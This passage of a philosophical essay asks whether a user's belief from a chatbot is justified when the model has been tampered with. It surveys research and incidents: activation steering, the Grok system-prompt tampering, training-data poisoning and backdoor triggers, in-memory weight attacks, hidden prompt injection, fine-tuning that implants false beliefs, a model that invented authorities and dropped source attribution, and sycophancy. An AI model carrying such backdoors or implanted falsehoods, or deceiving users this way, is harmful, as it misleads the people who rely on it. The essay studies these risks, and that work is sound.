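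Other experiments found factual answers much easier to change. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), Yu, Bulusu and colleagues asked five models, each with 2 to 14 billion weights, to say yes or no to simple statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Removing a single direction from the models' activations turned at least 98.6% of the truthful answers into false ones, and it worked as well in the larger models as in the smaller ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering switched "true" and "false" labels in almost all cases for every model tested except Qwen.

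These results do not directly contradict the blog post. Yu and colleagues searched for directions that would change the answers, which is a stronger method than subtracting "hawk" from "owl". They also blocked every output except "Yes" and "No", so their models could not answer incoherently.

That restriction matters for someone in Ana's position. If a chatbot starts to ramble before it says anything false, the user can tell something is wrong. But if an app reduces the model's output to a yes, or to a number in a temperature box, the same disturbance could produce a wrong answer that looks normal to her.

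### How much a yes is worth

A steered chatbot may provide poor evidence even if it usually gives right answers. Suppose, for example, that a model classifies claims as true or false, and its internal evidence about each claim is a single number. These numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. The model outputs "yes" if the number is above 0 and "no" otherwise.

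Without steering, the model answers yes to 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones. A yes therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, 0.841/0.159, or about 5.3. If steering adds 1 to the number every time, the model answers yes to 98% of true claims, but also to half of the false ones.

| Steering | Yes, if the claim is true | Yes, if it is false | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Odds against the claim after a no, starting from even odds |
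|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 5.3 to 1 |
| +1 | 98% | 50% | 1.95 | 22 to 1 |
| +2 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.19 | 118 to 1 |

If true and false claims are equally common, someone who believes the model whenever it says yes will be right 84% of the time without steering, 66% of the time at +1 and 54% of the time at +2. A no becomes stronger evidence that a claim is false, because the model says no only when its internal evidence against the claim is strong enough to outweigh the steering.

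Psychologists make the same distinction when they study how well people detect faint signals. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) explains that someone with a strong bias toward "yes" will report many signals that never occurred, however good their senses are. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies this theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

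d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

H is the share of true claims that get a yes, FA is the share of false claims that get a yes, and z converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates true claims from false ones. The criterion c measures how the model leans, and is negative when it leans toward yes. In the example, d′ is 2 at every steering strength, while c falls from 0 to −1 and then −2. The model still has its information about the claims, but a yes gives the user less of it.

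A user who knew how strongly the model was steered could correct for it, as Iizuka's clock owner does, but Ana doesn't know about the steering. If she trusts a yes from the +1 model as much as a yes from the unsteered model deserves, she will be about 84% confident in beliefs that are true 66% of the time.

Testing the model only on true claims would hide the problem, because its score would rise from 84% to 99.9% as the steering increased. Ana's question in the first version of her case is a test of this kind. The steered chatbot answers correctly, but its answer is weak evidence if it would also have said 350 °F had some other temperature been correct. The right temperature for cakes never changes much, so the practical way to check whether the chatbot's answers still vary with the facts is to ask about other things, such as meringues, which need a much cooler oven.

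### Whether real vectors behave this way

Steering can move a model toward one answer without improving its ability to tell when that answer is right. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes trials with two possible answers, 1 and 0, in which the steered model was often untruthful. When the right answer was 1, reversing the direction of the steering raised the number of truthful answers from 81 to 432 out of 504. But when the right answer was 0, the model answered 1 every time, whichever way it was steered at that strength.

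After the reversal, more of the model's answers were true, but they depended less on the facts and were also less informative to anyone who knew its pattern of errors. The model answered 0 only when the right answer was 1, so anyone who knew this could infer the right answer from a 0. It answered 0 in 423 of the 504 trials before the reversal, and in only 72 afterwards.

Other vectors do not add a constant push toward one answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. In a control experiment, the injections did not make Claude Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, favoured whichever answer a small Gemma model already leaned toward. The vector therefore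 helped when the model leaned toward the correct answer and made things worse when the model leaned toward the wrong one.

An effect like this would be easy to miss in the invented example, because doubling the internal evidence would move every number further from 0 without changing any answer. The likelihood ratio of a yes would still be 5.3. But if the chatbot also stated its confidence, it would state more confidence in its errors as well as in its correct answers.

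### Steering toward the truth

Researchers also use steering to make models more accurate. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested an early method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They looked for attention heads, small components within each layer, whose activations differed between true and false answers, and pushed the activations of the most informative heads toward the average for true answers.

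The main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Steering raised the score of Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering produced more truthful answers but also more refusals to comment. In another model, Vicuna, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score only from 51.5% to 74.0%.

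Many TruthfulQA questions have a popular but false answer, so a vector that merely made a model less likely to repeat popular claims could raise its score without making it better at separating truth from falsehood. Li and colleagues therefore tried the same vectors on other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These gains are small, but they suggest that the method did more than steer the model away from popular claims.

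Newer methods have reduced some of the drawbacks. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping over 96% of its answers informative. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) uses a classifier to decide when to steer, and its gains on TruthfulQA carried over to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering across many layers and improved honesty in six of seven models. Their test checks whether a model asserts something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true. This measures honesty rather than accuracy, so a model could do well on the test and still be sincerely wrong.

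Other results are less encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Vectors for particular kinds of truth raised the log odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by an average of 0.05, which increases the odds by about 5%. A vector for truth in general lowered the log odds by 0.07. The helpful vectors mostly reinforced correct answers that the model already favoured, and did little where it favoured the wrong one.

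Steering a model to be more truthful can also make it worse at other tasks. *Steer2Edit* (2026) compared three steering methods and found that, with each, accuracy on common-sense, programming and maths questions fell quickly as truthfulness rose. A vector meant to reduce flattery may have a similar side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), such a vector overlapped about equally with the activity behind flattering agreement and the activity behind agreement with facts. A chatbot steered this way might contradict Ana more often even when her guesses are good.

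### Whether a beneficial push harms justification

If Lyons is right that an influence is harmful exactly when it lowers reliability, then a method that made a chatbot more accurate about baking would do no harm. But a method can raise the chatbot's score in several ways, and these affect Ana's belief differently.

At best, steering makes the model separate true claims from false ones more sharply. In the invented example, moving the means from +1 and −1 to +1.5 and −1.5 would raise the likelihood ratio of a yes from 5.3 to about 14. A person who believes the answer is then relying on a better source, and it is hard to see why the improvement being deliberate should matter.

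A model can also become more accurate by answering less often. Suppose it says yes only above +1, says no only below −1, and otherwise declines to answer. A yes now has a likelihood ratio of 22, but the model declines nearly half of the questions. Ana would be better justified in believing the answers she got, but she would have to look up the rest in a cookbook.

The third way is harder to judge. Suppose nine in ten of the claims people ask about are true. Without steering, 84% of the model's answers are right. Steering by +1 raises this to 93%, even though the likelihood ratio of a yes falls to 1.95. Steering helps because the unsteered model's answers don't reflect how common true claims are, so it wrongly rejects many of them. An ideal reasoner who knew the proportion would add about 1.1 to the evidence. This fits the account by Bigelow and colleagues, since changing a prior can be an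 improvement if the old one was poor.

Yet the beliefs that people form from a yes become slightly less accurate, falling from 98% true to 95% true. A reliabilist who counts all the model's answers will prefer the steered version, while one who counts only the answers that lead someone to accept a claim will prefer the unsteered one. A rate of 95% may well be reliable enough for justification, but 90% of the claims were true before anyone asked, so the steered model's yes adds little. Someone who already knew that most such claims are true would also be counting the same information twice if she treated the yes as fully independent support, as with the baker whose chatbot agreed with all her guesses.

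Intervening on a model therefore does not by itself make Ana's belief unjustified. On a reliabilist view, an intervention that improves the model could make a belief justified when it otherwise would not have been. An internalist will add that Ana's reasons for confidence stay the same whether the model is secretly improved or secretly damaged.

### Hidden instructions

A company can also push a chatbot toward an answer by changing its system prompt, which most users never see. This happened in May 2025 to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. For several hours, it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the South African controversy instead.

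In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company also said that this person had bypassed its usual review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat noted that xAI's explanation was vague about who was responsible and about the technical details. This was the second such incident. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for a prompt change that made Grok censor sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

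An instruction can affect the value of an answer in much the same way as a vector. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether people or AI systems had written texts, and the prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Changing the stated share therefore acted much like the push in the invented example.

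If a chatbot follows an instruction to give one specific response regardless of the evidence, that response has a likelihood ratio of 1. A reader therefore learns nothing about the topic from it, even if it happens to be true.

People noticed the change to Grok because it also affected answers to questions about baseball, much as Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge when asked for pelican names. Someone who asked Grok about South African politics that day would have had much less reason to be suspicious, because the answer would have been on topic. If the instruction had affected only answers about its intended topic, the people it misled would have been the least likely to discover it.

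Afterwards xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review every change. Publishing the prompts makes it harder to hide an instruction like this one, if the published prompt is the one xAI actually uses. It would not expose a steering vector, which never appears in the prompt.

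## Backdoors and poisoned training data

A steering vector affects every answer while it is on, but the backdoor in Ana's third chatbot affects almost none of its answers. Under process reliabilism, whether her belief is justified therefore depends on which of the chatbot's other answers count towards its reliability. What a backdoor can make a model say also matters, and researchers have tested some of the possibilities.

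### With a trigger and without one

In an explainer for ScienceAlert, the AI researcher Seyedali Mirjalili distinguishes two kinds of data poisoning. Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's output for a particular query, and untargeted poisoning to make the model worse in general. Backdoors are the most common targeted kind. In Mirjalili's example, the trigger is a code word. A chatbot answers a question about a public figure normally but insults her if the question ends with that word.

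Poisoning can also spread a falsehood without a trigger. If someone posts the claim that lettuce cures cancer on many web pages, a model trained on those pages may repeat it to anyone who asks about cancer. Mirjalili classifies this kind of poisoning as untargeted, although it promotes one particular claim.

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where almost anybody can write. Planted text can affect a model only if it gets through the developer's collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text would get through, and concludes that public discussion pages are a possible route.

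### The 250-document experiment

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using more clean text for the larger models, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

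The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To detect it, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure that is high when the tokens are improbable. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work in any model. With 250 or 500, it worked in models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

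In smaller experiments, the team planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and another that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The models mostly behaved normally when the input contained a phrase similar to the trigger. More training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later fine-tuning that any chatbot Ana uses will have had. Anthropic says the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

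None of this shows that 250 documents could make a chatbot tell Ana to bake her cake at 450 °F. If the answer were gibberish, she would notice that something was wrong and wouldn't form a belief about oven temperature. To give a plausible false answer, the model must learn something more specific than producing noise, which may or may not take more documents.

### Plausible falsehoods

A false claim without a trigger also competes with true statements of the same fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 well-known facts. Some statements gave a wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models favoured the false answer in 5–9% of cases. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The training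 text contained only statements about these facts, so the percentages of false statements are not comparable with the 0.00016% in the gibberish experiment. The number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

The best-known study of plausible misinformation, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical claims. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. According to NYU Langone, where the lead researcher works, the team had not expected the benchmarks to miss the poisoned models.

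The effect was modest, but a patient might believe the false claims. The benchmark result also limits what a user can infer from a good score. Suppose a doctor trusts a medical model because it did well on a standard test. If a poisoned model would have done equally well, the score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about whether the model is poisoned. It is still evidence that the model answers most medical questions correctly, which may be enough to justify the doctor's belief on an ordinary question.

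Changing a model's weights directly can have a similar result. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1% of a model's weights to implant false biomedical claims. The model repeated the claims but still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied the effect of training models on real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from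 models trained on the misleading posts, 15 included an assertion that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on the neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than in the medical study. The results also differed quite a lot between the three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

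### Changing the weights in memory

Data poisoning happens before a model is finished. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changes the weights later, while they are in the memory of the computer running the model. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a report from CNN, describes two of the results. In one, the researchers greatly increased the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

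The attacker generally needs network access to one of two components that help run or manage the servers, and certain security settings must be off. Nvidia, which made the platform used in the demonstration, replied that the scenarios were hypothetical and not new to the industry. It also said that strong protections on memory access can block the attack.

Eclypsium sells security for AI infrastructure, so it benefits if people worry about such attacks, but two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an earlier attack on the memory of an Nvidia chip, in which changing a single bit could sharply reduce a model's accuracy. This supports the claim that attackers can tamper with weights in memory, but reducing a model's accuracy is easier than making it give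 a particular false answer.

This kind of attack makes Schneider's problem about new versions worse. When a developer releases a new version, users can at least find out that their old evidence may not apply to it. The attack changes the weights without a release, and two people using the same chatbot on the same day could get answers from different weights if different servers handle their questions.

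### Which process is Ana relying on?

Suppose Ana's backdoored chatbot is right 95% of the time when the trigger is absent and 2% of the time when it is present. One query in 10,000 contains the trigger. Its overall accuracy is then

0.9999 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9499

or 94.99%. The backdoor has lowered the chatbot's accuracy by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but for anyone who sends the trigger, it has made the chatbot almost useless.

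Earl Conee and Richard Feldman describe the difficulty this creates for reliabilists in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and recognises a maple tree. The process that forms her belief can be described as using eyesight, as identifying a tree by its leaves, or in countless other ways. Each description picks out a type of process with its own success rate. Process reliabilism therefore can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts. Conee and Feldman add that the choice must be principled, because otherwise reliabilists could pick whichever description gives the result they want.

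Ana's belief raises the same problem. The table gives the chatbot's accuracy under several descriptions, assuming that the trigger is as common in baking questions as in others and that the chatbot is as accurate about baking as about other topics.

| Description of the process | Accuracy that counts if the trigger is absent | Accuracy that counts if the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Asking this chatbot anything | 94.99% | 94.99% |
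| Asking it about baking | 94.99% | 94.99% |
| Asking it a question without the trigger, or one with it | 95% | 2% |
| Asking it this exact question, if it always chooses the most probable token | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% |

The first description makes Ana's belief only as justified as that of a user whose question contains the trigger, although the chatbot will almost certainly mislead that user. It also makes Ana's justification depend on other people's queries. If a popular website began adding the trigger to half of all queries, the chatbot's overall accuracy would fall to 48.5%. Ana's belief would then no longer be justified, even though her question, the chatbot's weights and the answer had not changed.

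Judging by topic works well for the fine-tuned chatbot, whose errors concern baking, but it does not help with a trigger that can appear in a question about anything. Even a topic containing only one fact may be too broad, as another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments shows. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and then compared the probabilities of the true and false answers. The models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of these tests.

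Tian and Rizoiu then used the models in a guessing game, in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards by asking a model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, favoured the false capital in 99.4% of the direct tests, but the program using it still picked the true one 88.4% of the time. Part of the difference arises because the program can correct one wrong answer out of seven. Even so, how reliable this model is about the capital of France depends a great deal on how someone uses it.

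Describing the process that produces a belief by the exact question asked is too narrow. A chatbot that always chooses the most probable token gives the same answer to the same question every time, so it is either always right or always wrong about that question. A belief based on its answer would then be justified exactly when it was true, which removes the difference between truth and justification.

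James Beebe proposed in 2004 that reliabilists should keep dividing a broad type until no further division makes a difference to reliability. This looks promising for backdoors, since the trigger makes an enormous difference to how reliable the chatbot is. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that the divisions would continue until every type was perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, which returns us to measuring reliability on the exact question asked. A chatbot that samples its answers is a partial exception, because if it answers "350" with probability 0.95 when Ana asks about her cake, its accuracy on that exact question is 95%.

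The third description, which separates questions with the trigger from questions without it, seems the best, but we need a reason to sort questions by the trigger and not, for example, by their length. One possible reason is that the model learned a separate response to the trigger in training, so the trigger changes how the network arrives at its answer. Lyons similarly argued in 2019 that we should describe a human thought process by the algorithm the mind follows and the settings that affect it. This proposal is harder to apply to a model, because every question runs through the same weights and we have to decide when two computations count as different processes. That decision is easy when a backdoor causes a drop from 95% to 2%, but it would be harder for poisoning that affects some questions about a subject slightly and others a lot.

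Conee and Feldman, who are internalists, present the problem as a reason to reject reliabilism. Michael Bishop replied in 2010 that it is everybody's problem. An internalist may hold that Ana is justified because chatbots have usually been right in her experience. But if she has seen them do well on capital cities and badly on song lyrics, the internalist also has to say which part of that experience is relevant to ovens.

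The choice between the first three descriptions makes almost no difference for Ana's question, which doesn't contain the trigger. The chatbot's accuracy is about 95% under all three, so a reliabilist who thinks that 95% is enough can call her belief justified without solving the generality problem. The choice matters for a user who unknowingly sends the trigger, because the process that user relies on is right either 94.99% or 2% of the time, depending on the description.

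### Could Ana easily have been misled?

Henry's belief that he was looking at a barn also seemed justified, but many philosophers deny that he knew it. One explanation is that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at one of the fake barns instead. If the only fake barns were on another continent, they would not threaten his knowledge.

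Suppose the backdoored chatbot is the only one Ana could have asked, and the trigger is a long string of random characters. She could not easily have typed it by accident, so the backdoor is like a fake barn on another continent. Now suppose the trigger is the word "fluffy", and she almost asked about a fluffy cake. She could then easily have read 450 °F and believed it. The correct temperature would still have been 350 °F, so her actual belief that it is 350 °F could not easily have been false. For this reason, defenders of safety usually ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief on the question, whatever its content.

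Whether Ana's belief is safe also depends on what the trigger does. If "fluffy" made the chatbot produce gibberish, as the trigger did in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, Ana would have formed no belief about the oven after typing it, so that backdoor would not make her belief that the oven should be set to 350 °F unsafe, however close she came to typing the word.

The random string and the word "fluffy" could each appear in one query in 10,000, the string perhaps because some website adds it. The chatbot's overall accuracy is then 94.99% in both cases, so it cannot explain why Ana's knowledge seems more fragile in one of them. Duncan Pritchard has made a similar point about lotteries. Someone with a one-in-a-million ticket will almost certainly lose, but most philosophers deny that she knows this before she hears the result. Pritchard argues that she doesn't know because she would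 have won if only a few balls had fallen differently.

By this standard, ordinary sampling may threaten Ana's knowledge more than the backdoor does. The chatbot that samples would tell four in a hundred users 325 °F, which is 400 times as often as anyone sends the trigger. A strict safety condition would imply that Ana doesn't know the right temperature even if nobody has altered the chatbot. She might meet a more lenient version, which requires only that her method would have led to the truth in nearly all similar cases.

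The generality problem arises here too, because safety depends on what counts as forming a belief in the same way. It seems better to define the method broadly, so that it includes any case that the person could not have told apart from her own in the relevant respect. Ana would have noticed that she was typing "fluffy", but not that the word made any difference, so her method includes the case where she types it. Defining her method as asking questions without the trigger would make her belief safe from the backdoor even though she nearly typed "fluffy", but Henry's belief could be made safe just as easily by defining his method as looking at real barns.

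Not everyone thinks that knowledge requires safety. Sosa holds that Henry does know, at least in a basic sense, because he is right through competent use of his eyesight. If a similar account applied to sources, Ana could know the temperature even if she came close to typing the trigger, as long as the answer she read was right because the chatbot had learned it from good recipes.

### A trigger aimed at Ana

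An attacker who wants to mislead Ana would choose a trigger she is likely to send. Suppose it appears in one in five of her questions but in hardly anyone else's. Overall accuracy is still 94.99%, but the chatbot is right about only 76.4% of her questions. If half of her questions contained the trigger, it would be right about only 48.5% of them. A reliabilist who counts everybody's questions will say Ana's belief is justified, but one who counts only hers may say it is not. The company could truthfully tell her that the chatbot is right about 95% of the time, and she would have no way of knowing that this figure didn't apply to her.

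A backdoor threatens Ana's knowledge more than her justification, even when she happens not to send the trigger. Suppose a prankster puts up a fake barn wherever Henry is about to drive, but has a flat tyre today. Henry sees a real barn, and his eyes work normally. His belief is true only because of the flat tyre, and he could easily have been wrong. Ana is in a similar position if she usually types the trigger but happened to phrase her question differently today. Since a phrase that only resembles the trigger usually has no effect, she would get no warning if she came close to typing it.

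The attacker's aims also matter. If he wants to mislead Ana about her investments and has not tampered with answers about baking, the trigger would not have changed the answer about her cake, so her belief about the oven is safe from him.

Eclypsium thinks states could use its method against a particular AI user. In that case, what Ana knows could depend on the security settings of a server she has never heard of. If the server's memory protections are on, an attacker may have had no easy way to change the weights. If the protections are off and the attacker already has network access, then even if he did not change the weights, he could easily have done so just before she asked.

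An attacker may be able to manipulate a model's answers without touching its training data or weights. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that someone can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that a model later reads, and says this is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for deployed tools that look things up. If Ana's chatbot searched the web before answering, a page with hidden instructions could mislead her even though the chatbot's weights were as the developer had left them. Whether she could easily have been misled would then depend on which pages the chatbot was likely to read.

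## Unusual fine-tuning

Ana is safe from the backdoor in her third chatbot as long as she doesn't send the trigger. The false documents behind the fourth chatbot can affect anyone who asks it about baking. The damage depends on how completely the training replaced what the model had learned about ovens. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning can change answers on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

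### Implanting 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim was true. They had one language model use it to write news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that treated the claim as established. They then fine-tuned another, the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, ranging from invented news to "egregious" errors that contradict basic knowledge.

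Some tests measured whether a model used the false claim it was trained on or only repeated it. The model trained on the baking documents had to write code for a smart oven, explain temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Except for the egregious claims, the fine-tuned models consistently applied what they had learned. The false law of gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. All the training documents were in English, but answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean fitted the false claims about as often as answers in English did.

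Other tests tried to get the models to abandon the false claims. In one, the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the share of answers that fitted the false claims. When Anthropic's Claude argued against a claim over four turns, the fine-tuned models often argued back that Claude was wrong. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F but then settled on 450 °F.

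A model could learn to output "450" while its activations still marked the statement as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. On most of the implanted topics, it classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. They also tried a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model. They trained it on other implanted claims, both true and false, so it could use any difference between the two. It identified most of the false implanted claims, but not the most plausible ones.

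| Class of claim | Example | Could the model spot the error in a text? | Did the stricter probe identify the claim as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually not | No |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually not | In two of five cases |
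| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually not | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often | Yes |

The probe's successes do not show that the model treated those claims as false. The probe may instead have been detecting words that express surprise, which are more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text.

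### Why prompts and direct edits had shallower effects

A persuasive system prompt adds a claim to the model's input but does not change its weights, which still store what it learned about ovens. This probably explains why prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged. Models openly told to pretend behaved similarly. They answered direct questions as if the claim were true, but did so much less when also told to scrutinise it. So in one respect a prompted chatbot is a better source for Ana than a fine-tuned one, since she might get the right temperature just by asking whether it is sure.

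Direct editing changes a link between two things inside the network, such as baking cakes and 350 °F. This suits a claim that fits in a short sentence. To implant a whole description, Slocum and colleagues had to break it into many single-sentence edits. Short sentences left out the context needed to connect them into a coherent story, but including that context in longer sentences interfered with the edit. Making more edits did not consistently help.

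The variety of the documents also mattered. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked a model directly about the claim, but they worked much worse on indirect tasks. Asking a chatbot for the temperature would therefore not show how much a false claim had affected its recipes and other advice.

Even varied documents were less effective at implanting egregious claims. On most tests, the probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the claim was implanted. A likely reason is that the law of gravity is connected to a great deal of physics that the documents didn't change, whereas little else depends on what a golfer decided in 2022. This is a problem for users because the falsehoods a model defends best are the plausible ones, which users are also least likely to reject.

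Labelling the documents as false made surprisingly little difference. The researchers put a notice at the top of each one saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked, the models could recognise such documents as untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed the models' answers. A human reader who saw the notice would have a strong undercutting defeater. Even Tom, who learned about baking from false cookbooks, could have doubted a cookbook that described itself as fiction.

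### False facts supplied in the prompt

Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any statement placed in a marked part of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, showing the relevant claim before each one, and then tested it on claims it had not seen. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before fine-tuning to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

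The original model sometimes went along with the claims too, but it almost always mentioned where they came from. An answer that begins "according to the facts provided" would help a user by showing that it depends on somebody else's statement. After the training, the model often left out the source. In one example, it used a false claim while debugging code, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated.

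The effect was weaker than with separate training on each claim. The model backed down more often when a user told it twice that it was wrong, and egregious claims were again hard to implant. Sutradhar and Roger then added another training stage that rewarded the model for relying on a claim without naming its source. This improved several results, but they note that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

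They therefore also looked for signs of disagreement inside the model by translating its middle-layer activations into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but much less in the trained model. They tested only models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and more capable models might be better at detecting that a claim conflicts with what they have learned. If the method works on larger models, a company could change what its chatbot treats as true by editing one line of hidden text, and users might not be able to tell from the answers.

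### Confidence and supporting detail

The fine-tuned chatbot can sound as confident about 450 °F as the unaltered one does about 350 °F, and its supporting details can also mislead. Slocum and colleagues found that made-up conversations could implant claims about as well as documents did. One of these conversations cites a real textbook, *Professional Baking*, as an authority for the 450 °F standard. If Ana asked a chatbot trained on such text for a source, it might name a real book.

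Fine-tuning can also remove a useful sign of caution. When the researchers asked the original model about events after its training data ended, it refused to answer for that reason about half the time. The fine-tuned models refused only about 20% of the time.

Standing by an answer when challenged isn't a reliable sign that the answer is true either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that chat models drop a correct answer on 10–80% of questions when the user objects, depending on the model and the wording. If a user tests two chatbots by arguing with them, the accurate one could therefore give in while the one with the implanted falsehood keeps its answer.

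### Effects outside the training topic

In the examples so far, training changed what a model says about the subject of its documents. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure computer code, can also make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks (published in *Nature* in January 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, list illegal recommendations and disturbing views among the results.

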